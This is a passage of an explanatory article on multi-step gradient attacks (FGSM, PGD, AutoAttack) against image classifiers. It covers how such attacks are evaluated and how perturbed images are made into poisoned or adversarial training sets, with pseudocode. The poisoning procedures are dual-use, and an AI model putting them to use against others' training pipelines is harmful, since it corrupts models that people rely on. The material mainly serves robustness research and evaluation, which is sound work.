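# Training data perturbed by multi-step gradient attacks: how it is made and what models learn from it

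## What is an adversarial example, and how can it become training data?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can shift the pixel values in a photograph of a bus by amounts that people barely notice, causing a model that recognised the original to misclassify it as an ostrich, while a person still sees a bus. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the changed picture and the original is called the perturbation. Most work on adversarial examples concerns attacks on finished models, but these pictures can also be used as training data, where they change what a new model learns. The new model may fail on ordinary pictures, learn the task from labels that look wrong, or, under some procedures, become resistant to attack.

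*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the idea to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". In its best-known demonstration, the image network AlexNet classified a set of photographs correctly, then labelled every one an ostrich after they were altered. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also credits Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) with independently discovering the method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Szegedy's group ran a slow search for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,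 replaced that search with a single quick calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%.

### Pixels, labels and loss

A computer stores a digital image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures used in many experiments in this field, each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file layout with one byte for the label, followed by 3,072 bytes for the picture. Each picture byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, where 0 means none of that colour and 255 means the maximum. Programs commonly divide these numbers by 255 before using them, so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

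CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, split evenly among ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Random guessing therefore scores 10%. A model that scores about 10% on the test images has learned nothing useful about them, and one that scores far below 10% has learned something that steers it towards wrong answers.

ImageNet is much larger. Researchers normally use the version from an annual recognition contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. It has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked what each one showed. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Some classes differ only slightly, such as the 120 breeds of dog. A full-size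 photograph also has far more pixel values than a CIFAR-10 picture, so experiments on ImageNet take more computation and are rarer.

A classifier is a function that takes the list of pixel values and returns a label. The classifiers here are neural networks, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) builds up from single neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. The last layer produces a score for each class, the program converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Everything the network has learned is stored in the weights and constants, which researchers write together as $\theta$ and usually just call the weights.

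The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, is a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an image $x$ with label $y$. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. If a picture of a cat is labeled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The loss depends on the label as well as the image, so if someone relabels the cat as a dog, a network that confidently answers "cat" now has a high loss, and training will push it to change its answer.

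### One loss, two gradients

A gradient lists, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The program keeps the pictures fixed, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times across the training set.

An attack uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixel values, and changes the image while keeping the weights fixed. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, works for both weights and pixels, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

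Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation. Next to ordinary training it looks like this:

$$\text{training:}\quad \min_\theta \; \text{average of } L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack:}\quad \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, say "dog" for a cat, lowers $L(\theta, x+\delta, \text{dog})$ instead. The standard way to do either in many small steps is projected gradient descent (PGD).

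### The budget

The budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change the picture. Without it, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and the exercise would be pointless. A CIFAR-10 picture can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. The pictures within the budget form a ball around that point, and the ball's shape depends on the distance measure.

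The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm (pronounced "L-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. All 3,072 values may change by the full 8 steps at once, so the "ball" of allowed images is shaped like a box. The attack must also keep every value between 0 and 255, so a value of 3 can drop no lower than 0.

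The other common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for resistance to attack, uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker can use that budget to move every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or to move a single value halfway across the scale. The ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps forbids the second option, but it allows a perturbation that moves every value by 8 steps, which has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, and a result under one norm does not automatically carry over to the other.

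Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, that comes to about 96m. Changing one value from its minimum to its maximum, which is visible on close inspection, moves the score by only m on average. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, they typically move the score by less than 2m. Deep networks are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation for them, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that commonly used networks are linear enough to be vulnerable to the same effect.

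Chosen perturbations can reduce accuracy more than much larger random ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought accuracy down to 0% with perturbations whose typical size was about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

There is some disagreement about how visible a perturbation of 8/255 is. Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same, a weaker condition than invisibility. For ImageNet they use 4/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms identify the attacked images almost perfectly, and that gradient attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution grows.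 A person might not notice a perturbation that a program detects, but the objection matters for anyone who hopes to get perturbed images past a careful data collector.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so a single successful perturbation makes an image count as an error. Robust accuracy can be much lower than clean accuracy. A model that led the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

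Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images. A badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret, or to compare with one from another paper, unless the norm, the perturbation budget and the attack are stated with it.

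### From test input to training data

NIST sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, while in a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data a model will learn from. Poisoning does not require access to the inputs the model receives later, and it can affect the model's output even on unaltered images.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained network give a wrong answer, such as a cat picture changed until the network answers "dog". Showing the picture to the network doesn't change the network's weights. To use the picture as training data, whoever builds the training set must label it either "cat", the original label, or "dog", the attack's target. Training a new network then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on that picture and label, which favours any features that help predict the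 label. If the perturbation helps, the new network can learn it alongside or instead of ordinary features such as whiskers.

Developers may perturb their own training images to make a model more robust, and people who publish photographs may perturb them so that they are of little use to companies that collect them for training. Szegedy and colleagues tried the developer's approach in their first paper. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, constantly replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data for a small network on MNIST. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. However, the improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the values passed between the network's layers, so the result is not quite evidence about perturbed images alone.

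An image is adversarial only in relation to a model that misclassifies it. When one network, the crafting model, is used to make the perturbations and a different network, the learner, trains on the result, "perturbed image" is the safer term. The learner starts with different weights and may have a different architecture, so perturbations made for the crafting model might not affect it. Between models that have already been trained, perturbations often do transfer, though unevenly. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations made for one linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers on 2% of the images. Perturbations made for another linear classifier, trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights, fooled the same network on 48.1%, but they were also more than twice as large.

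## How does a multi-step gradient attack compute a perturbation?

A multi-step gradient attack repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value outside the perturbation budget to within it. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which can be understood as a series of small FGSM steps.

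### One step: FGSM

FGSM spends the whole budget at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function turns positive entries into +1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves 0 unchanged. If raising a pixel's red value would raise the loss, FGSM raises that value by ε, regardless of how much the loss would change.

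Under an ℓ∞ budget, keeping only the sign of each gradient component and discarding its size is the best choice as long as the loss is roughly linear near the image. The same argument applies as for the linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, so changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, and the attacker may as well move every value by the full ε.

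Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this reasoning is exact for logistic regression, a model that passes a weighted sum of the pixel values through a fixed curve. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of FGSM digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A deep network is harder to attack this way because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only close to $x$. Once all 3,072 values have moved by 8 units, the gradient may be quite different.

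### Many steps: the iterative method and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take a smaller step and compute the gradient again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big\}$$

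The step size α is how far each value moves in one step. The clipping function then brings back any value that has left the budget or the valid range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 that gives 10 steps, two more than the 8 needed to reach the edge of the budget.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a trained Inception v3 classifier. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget ε barely lowered it further until ε passed 32, where the noise is quite visible. The iterative method lowered accuracy more at every budget below 48. They attribute the difference to FGSM adding full-strength noise everywhere, while the iterative method makes finer changes that leave the picture intact.

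Mądry and colleagues recognised the iterative method as a form of projected gradient descent, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. The word "descent" is confusing here, since the attack raises the loss, but raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. They also started each run from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. In pseudocode, with pixel values from 0 to 255:

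```
input: image x, label y, weights θ, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

δ ← a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel value
δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the pixel values
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)              (step)
    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)               (projection)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x      (valid pixel values)
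return x + δ
```

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. The ℓ∞ budget is a box, so the program finds that point by cutting each value that exceeds its limit back to the limit. The random start matters mostly when someone runs the attack more than once, because different starts can lead to different perturbations. If every run against the same network started from the original image, they would all produce the same perturbation.

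Computing more gradients makes the attack much stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which it classified with 95.2% accuracy. With a budget of 8, FGSM reduced the accuracy to 32.7%, PGD with seven steps of size 2 reduced it to 4.1%, and PGD with 20 steps reduced it to 3.5%.

### Two worked examples

In this example, a pixel has an original value of 100 and the attack has a budget of 8, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. The attack takes seven steps of size 2, starting from the original value to keep the arithmetic simple. The gradient for this pixel is positive for the first five steps and negative for the last two.

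| Step | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | + | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | + | 106 | 106 |
| 4 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 6 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 7 | − | 104 | 104 |

The fifth step exceeds the budget, so the projection undoes it. The gradient's sign can change between steps because the network is nonlinear, so this value's effect on the loss depends on the other 3,071 values, which are also changing. The final perturbation for this value is +4. FGSM uses only the first gradient and would have left the value at 108.

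To see the effect on the loss, suppose the image is a single number, the loss is δ(10 − δ), and the budget is again 8. The gradient, 10 − 2δ, is positive at δ = 0, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, where the loss is 16. This step goes far past the peak at δ = 5, where the loss is 25.

Starting from zero, steps of 2 take δ to 2, 4 and 6, with losses of 16, 24 and 24. At 6 the gradient is −2, so the next step goes back to 4, where the gradient is +2, and the attack then alternates between the two. After seven steps it ends at δ = 6 with a loss of 24, which is much better than FGSM but still short of the maximum. Steps of 1 would reach the maximum exactly, but would take five gradients instead of the two or three needed to get near it with steps of 2.

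In this example, it makes no difference whether the attack stops at 4 or 6. On a real network, the last point can have a lower loss than an earlier one, so some versions of PGD store every point and return the one with the highest loss. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the algorithm in that form.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

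Everything so far has been untargeted: the attack raises the loss for the original label and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a label that the attacker has picked. Only the label and one sign change:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big\}$$

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a targeted version because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image. This attack made the network misclassify most images, even when the perturbation was limited to a fairly small size.

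Several targeted runs, each aimed at a different wrong class, can test a network more strongly than repeated untargeted runs, even though forcing one particular wrong answer is harder than forcing any wrong answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared five untargeted runs from random starts with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes that the network scored highest. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), the targeted runs fooled the network on more images in 35 of 36 comparisons.

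### The ℓ2 version

Under an ℓ2 budget, the pixels share one allowance, so the sizes of the gradients matter again. The attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has become too long:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad \text{then, if } \lVert\delta\rVert_2 > \varepsilon:\quad \delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

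If an image had only two pixel values, with gradients 3 and 4, the ℓ∞ attack would move both by α, and the ℓ2 attack would move them by 0.6α and 0.8α. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.6 would be multiplied by 0.5/0.6, which keeps its direction. Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards keeps the perturbation within the budget, because it only moves values closer to the original.

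### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The number of steps times the step size should be at least ε, or no value can move from its original to the edge of the budget. The usual seven steps of size 2 allow a total movement of 14 under a budget of 8, which leaves room to reverse direction, though a value that starts at one edge cannot reach the other, 16 units away. Larger steps cross the box faster but then move back and forth around the peak, as in the toy example.

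Restarts are the other way to spend computation. The program runs the whole attack again from a new random point, and an image counts as fooled if any of the runs succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tried several combinations on an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
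| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The attack in the last row uses fifty times as much computation as the one in the second row and lowers accuracy by another 3.9 percentage points. That difference matters when reporting robust accuracy, because the figure is supposed to cover every perturbation in the budget. Someone who needs only one effective perturbation per image has much less reason to run the extra computation.

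### The restart study and the "universal" attack

Finding the worst perturbation within the budget is hard in theory, because the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever one is nearby. To test how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on PGD examples.

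The peaks were about as far apart as two points picked at random in the box typically are, which for CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255 is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.42. The perturbations were also at nearly 90° to each other, so different runs found different perturbations. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

Yet the final losses for each image and network were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers in 100,000 runs. If that holds generally, it hardly matters which local maximum an attack finds, and a few restarts should work about as well as a huge number.

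From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is in effect a "universal" first-order attack. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They claimed that no such attack will find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other first-order attacks too.

I would read the conjecture narrowly, and so, to a fair extent, did its proposers.

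Clustering among the peaks that PGD reaches is not evidence about peaks it cannot reach, and 100,000 starting points are very few for a box with 3,072 dimensions. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher peaks may exist, and argue only that first-order methods have trouble finding them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues list this as the "key caveat" in their slides on the same work, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*. The conjecture also assumes that the gradient is informative.

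### When the gradient misleads

PGD has no other source of information than the gradient, so a flat or wrong gradient stops it, even if the network is easy to fool. This can happen with perfectly ordinary cross-entropy loss. Write $z_i$ for the score that the network gives to class $i$ and $p_i$ for the resulting probability. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

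The sum includes only the wrong classes, so if the network is almost certain of the right answer, every $p_i$ in it is close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose the score for "cat" leads the runner-up by 20. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes none of the network's answers, but the lead becomes 200 and the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then zero, so the PGD step doesn't change the input.

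Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had almost no effect until they divided the scores by a constant. A targeted attack avoids this problem because the probability of the target class starts near 0, where the loss for that class is steep.

Other defences make the gradient unusable, whether or not their designers intended it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Some included an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Some changed the image or the network at random on each run, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to average behaviour. Others passed the image through a network many times, which can make the gradient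 extremely small or extremely large.

Each of these has a workaround. For an operation like rounding, the attacker runs the network as usual and replaces the operation with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For long chains of computation, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain. Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

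They also list five symptoms of a gradient attack that has gone wrong:

- A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

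The third is probably the easiest to check. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could swap in a different picture, so any attack that still fails must be faulty. But passing all five checks proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases among defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

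### AutoPGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein attribute many bad evaluations to standard PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their AutoPGD adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole box, and checks progress at set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint, AutoPGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each step also includes part of the previous one, which smooths the path.

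The toy loss δ(10 − δ) shows why this helps. Steps of 2 alternate between δ = 4 and δ = 6 without raising the loss. The rule would then cut the step to 1, and the next step from either point would reach the maximum at δ = 5.

For the loss, Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being the usual name for the class scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

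The DLR is the correct class's lead over its best rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with a minus sign in front. If the correct class scores 12 and the others score 9 and 2, the DLR is −3/10, and it stays −3/10 if the scores are 120, 90 and 20. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number therefore no longer flattens the gradient. The DLR is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

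Changing the loss seems to matter more than changing the step rule. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, and AutoPGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss. Switching AutoPGD to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%. With cross-entropy, AutoPGD beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. It lost mainly on networks with misleading gradients, where an extremely large fixed step worked best.

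No single attack was reliable on every network, which is the case for combining them. The four parts of AutoAttack are:

- AutoPGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- AutoPGD with a targeted form of the DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's scores and no gradient.

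Croce and Hein ran this attack on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.48% under AutoPGD with cross-entropy and 0% under the targeted DLR version. They used the same settings for every model, without tuning the attack to each defence.

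The results also bear on the "universal" conjecture. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and AutoPGD with plain cross-entropy alone lowered it to 44.75%, so PGD had been nearly as effective as the stronger attacks. On their MNIST network, both gradient-based versions of AutoPGD left robust accuracy at 90.57%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.56%. This does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it shows that robustness to the best gradient attack does not guarantee robustness to every attack.

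AutoAttack needs far more computation than seven-step PGD, which takes 14 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count 9,727 passes for an image that goes through all four parts of AutoAttack. AutoAttack also misses some perturbations that would work, because it targets only nine of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Melamed and colleagues choose the nine differently, dividing each class's score gap by how fast that gap changes as the pixels change. Their method broke two ImageNet photographs that AutoAttack had failed to break, by targeting the classes that the network ranked 18th and 52nd. It was about five times faster than AutoAttack, and in their tests it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some others.

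### How researchers evaluate robustness now

AutoAttack is still the default attack for evaluating robustness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench benchmark. Croce and Hein originally proposed it only as a minimum test for any new defence.

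Researchers often run a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100, and attacks a quarter of the CIFAR test images. It states that some borderline images will survive as a result. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the attacks on 1,024 validation images. Such results are fine for comparing models within one paper, but they should not be compared with full AutoAttack results.

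*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". One of its examples is TRADES, an established method of training robust models, which can produce misleading gradients under certain settings. Another is purification, in which an image generator cleans each picture before the classifier receives it. Earlier tests made purification look stronger than it is because they ran the random cleaning process only once and computed its gradients wrongly.

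One answer is to check the attack as well as the model. Gupta and colleagues ran PGD on networks of different sizes, repeated the test with AutoAttack, and used the Indicators of Attack Failure package to look for known faults in how a gradient attack ran. Plain PGD remains common in newer areas. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used untargeted PGD on two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on the original pictures, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially at larger budgets.

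## How is the attack applied to a whole training set?

To perturb a whole training set, a program runs PGD on every image against one trained network and saves the changed images with their labels. A new network, the learner, then trains on the saved images in the usual way. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the program uses the learner's current weights to attack each image again every time the learner trains on it, rather than saving a dataset.

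### Making a fixed perturbed dataset

The procedure for a fixed dataset looks like this:

```
train a crafting model on the clean images, then freeze its weights θ*
for each image x with original label y:
    choose a target class t, or none for an untargeted attack
    x' ← result of PGD on x against θ*, within the budget ε
    round x' to whole pixel values
    save x' with label y (original) or label t (target)
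train a learner, from new random weights, on the saved images
```

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, as their crafting model for CIFAR-10. They trained it for 40 epochs (passes over the training set), then ran 250 steps of PGD on each image with a budget of 8/255 and kept the original labels. They trained their learners for 100 epochs.

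An attacker would ideally search for the perturbations that leave the trained learner with the highest loss on ordinary images. But the learner's final weights depend on all the perturbations, so each step of that search would need a gradient through an entire training run, which is intractable for neural networks. As a shortcut, Fowl and colleagues freeze the crafting model's weights $\theta^*$ and maximise $L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)$ for each image. Each perturbation is then independent of the others, so the program can process the images in any order or on many machines, and a website could perturb photographs as they arrive.

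PGD produces fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file holds only whole numbers, so the values must be rounded. Rounding cannot push a value outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because the limits are also whole numbers, but it can make a perturbation slightly exceed an ℓ2 budget. It typically moves a value by about 0.3, which over 3,072 values gives a total error of length about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. Because the rounding errors point in more or less random directions, a perturbation of length 0.5 grows only to about 0.504. The file format should also be lossless, such as PNG, because JPEG compression would change the values again.

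### Fixed or recomputed perturbations

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. A mini-batch is the small group of images that the program uses for one update of the weights:

```
start the learner with random weights θ
for each mini-batch, in every epoch:
    x' ← result of PGD on each image x against the current θ
    change θ to lower the loss L(θ, x', y)
    discard x'
```

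A learner trained on a fixed dataset only has to fit one perturbed version of each image. In adversarial training, the perturbation changes as the learner changes, so the learner has to get the whole neighbourhood of each image right. The number of steps also tends to differ. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used 100 steps per image for their fixed datasets and seven for adversarial training, which repeats them in every epoch.

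Their fixed datasets also differ from that of Fowl and colleagues in the label. Ilyas and colleagues pushed each image towards a target class and then saved it under that class, so a picture that a person sees as a cat might carry the label "deer". Combining the two choices gives four procedures:

| Perturbations | Label | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original | Main dataset of Fowl and colleagues | The learner fits its training images but can score below chance on ordinary ones |
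| Fixed | Target | Datasets of Ilyas and colleagues | The learner classifies many ordinary images correctly, although its training labels look wrong |
| Recomputed | Original | Adversarial training | The learner becomes resistant to attack and loses some clean accuracy |
| Recomputed | Target | No standard method | Attack and training would lower the same loss, so nothing would teach the learner to resist |

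The result in the last row is an inference from the two objectives. The closest published method is probably the one in *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which alternates between training a network and adjusting the images, and lowers the loss for the original label in both phases. It then saves the adjusted images, so the learner still gets a fixed dataset.

### Choosing the target class

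A targeted attack needs a rule for choosing the wrong class, which an untargeted attack doesn't specify. The two common rules are to draw a class at random for each image or to apply a fixed permutation, which assigns every image of one class the same other class as its target. Ilyas and colleagues tried both, with $t = (y+1) \bmod C$ as the permutation, where $C$ is the number of classes. In CIFAR-10's numbering, this makes deer (4) the target for cats (3) and airplanes (0) the target for trucks (9). Fowl and colleagues moved each class by three places instead, so the target for cats was frogs, the target for frogs was trucks, and no class was its own target.

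If the images keep their original labels, a permutation teaches the learner to associate each label with another class's pattern. For example, every training image labeled "cat" contains a faint pattern that the crafting model associates with frogs. On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted attacks could push most images into a small number of classes, so the same pattern appears under many labels and doesn't help the learner tell them apart. A ResNet-18 trained on their untargeted ImageNet images still reached 36.63% clean accuracy, compared with 1.45% for the permutation and 66.56% for unperturbed images.

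Untargeted attacks also depend heavily on the random starting point. Fowl and colleagues state that their untargeted results come from one of their better datasets, so those figures are better than a single attempt would typically produce. In their published code, *adversarial poisons*, they recommend particular random seeds for the untargeted version and offer one of their best datasets as a download.

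The trade-off between random targets and a permutation is different if the images carry the target label. With random targets, the visible content doesn't help predict the label, since a picture labeled "deer" is equally likely to show any class. A permutation makes the content predictive but misleading. In the scheme of Ilyas and colleagues, every image labeled "deer" shows a cat, so a learner can fit the labels by recognising cats and calling them deer, which would give it wrong answers on ordinary images. Random targets are therefore the easier case, and they gave higher clean accuracy.

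An untargeted attack has no target label to save, but the crafting model's prediction can serve as the label. Fowl and colleagues relabeled their images with these predictions, using the most probable class in one version and the full list of probabilities in another.

### Steps, attacks and crops

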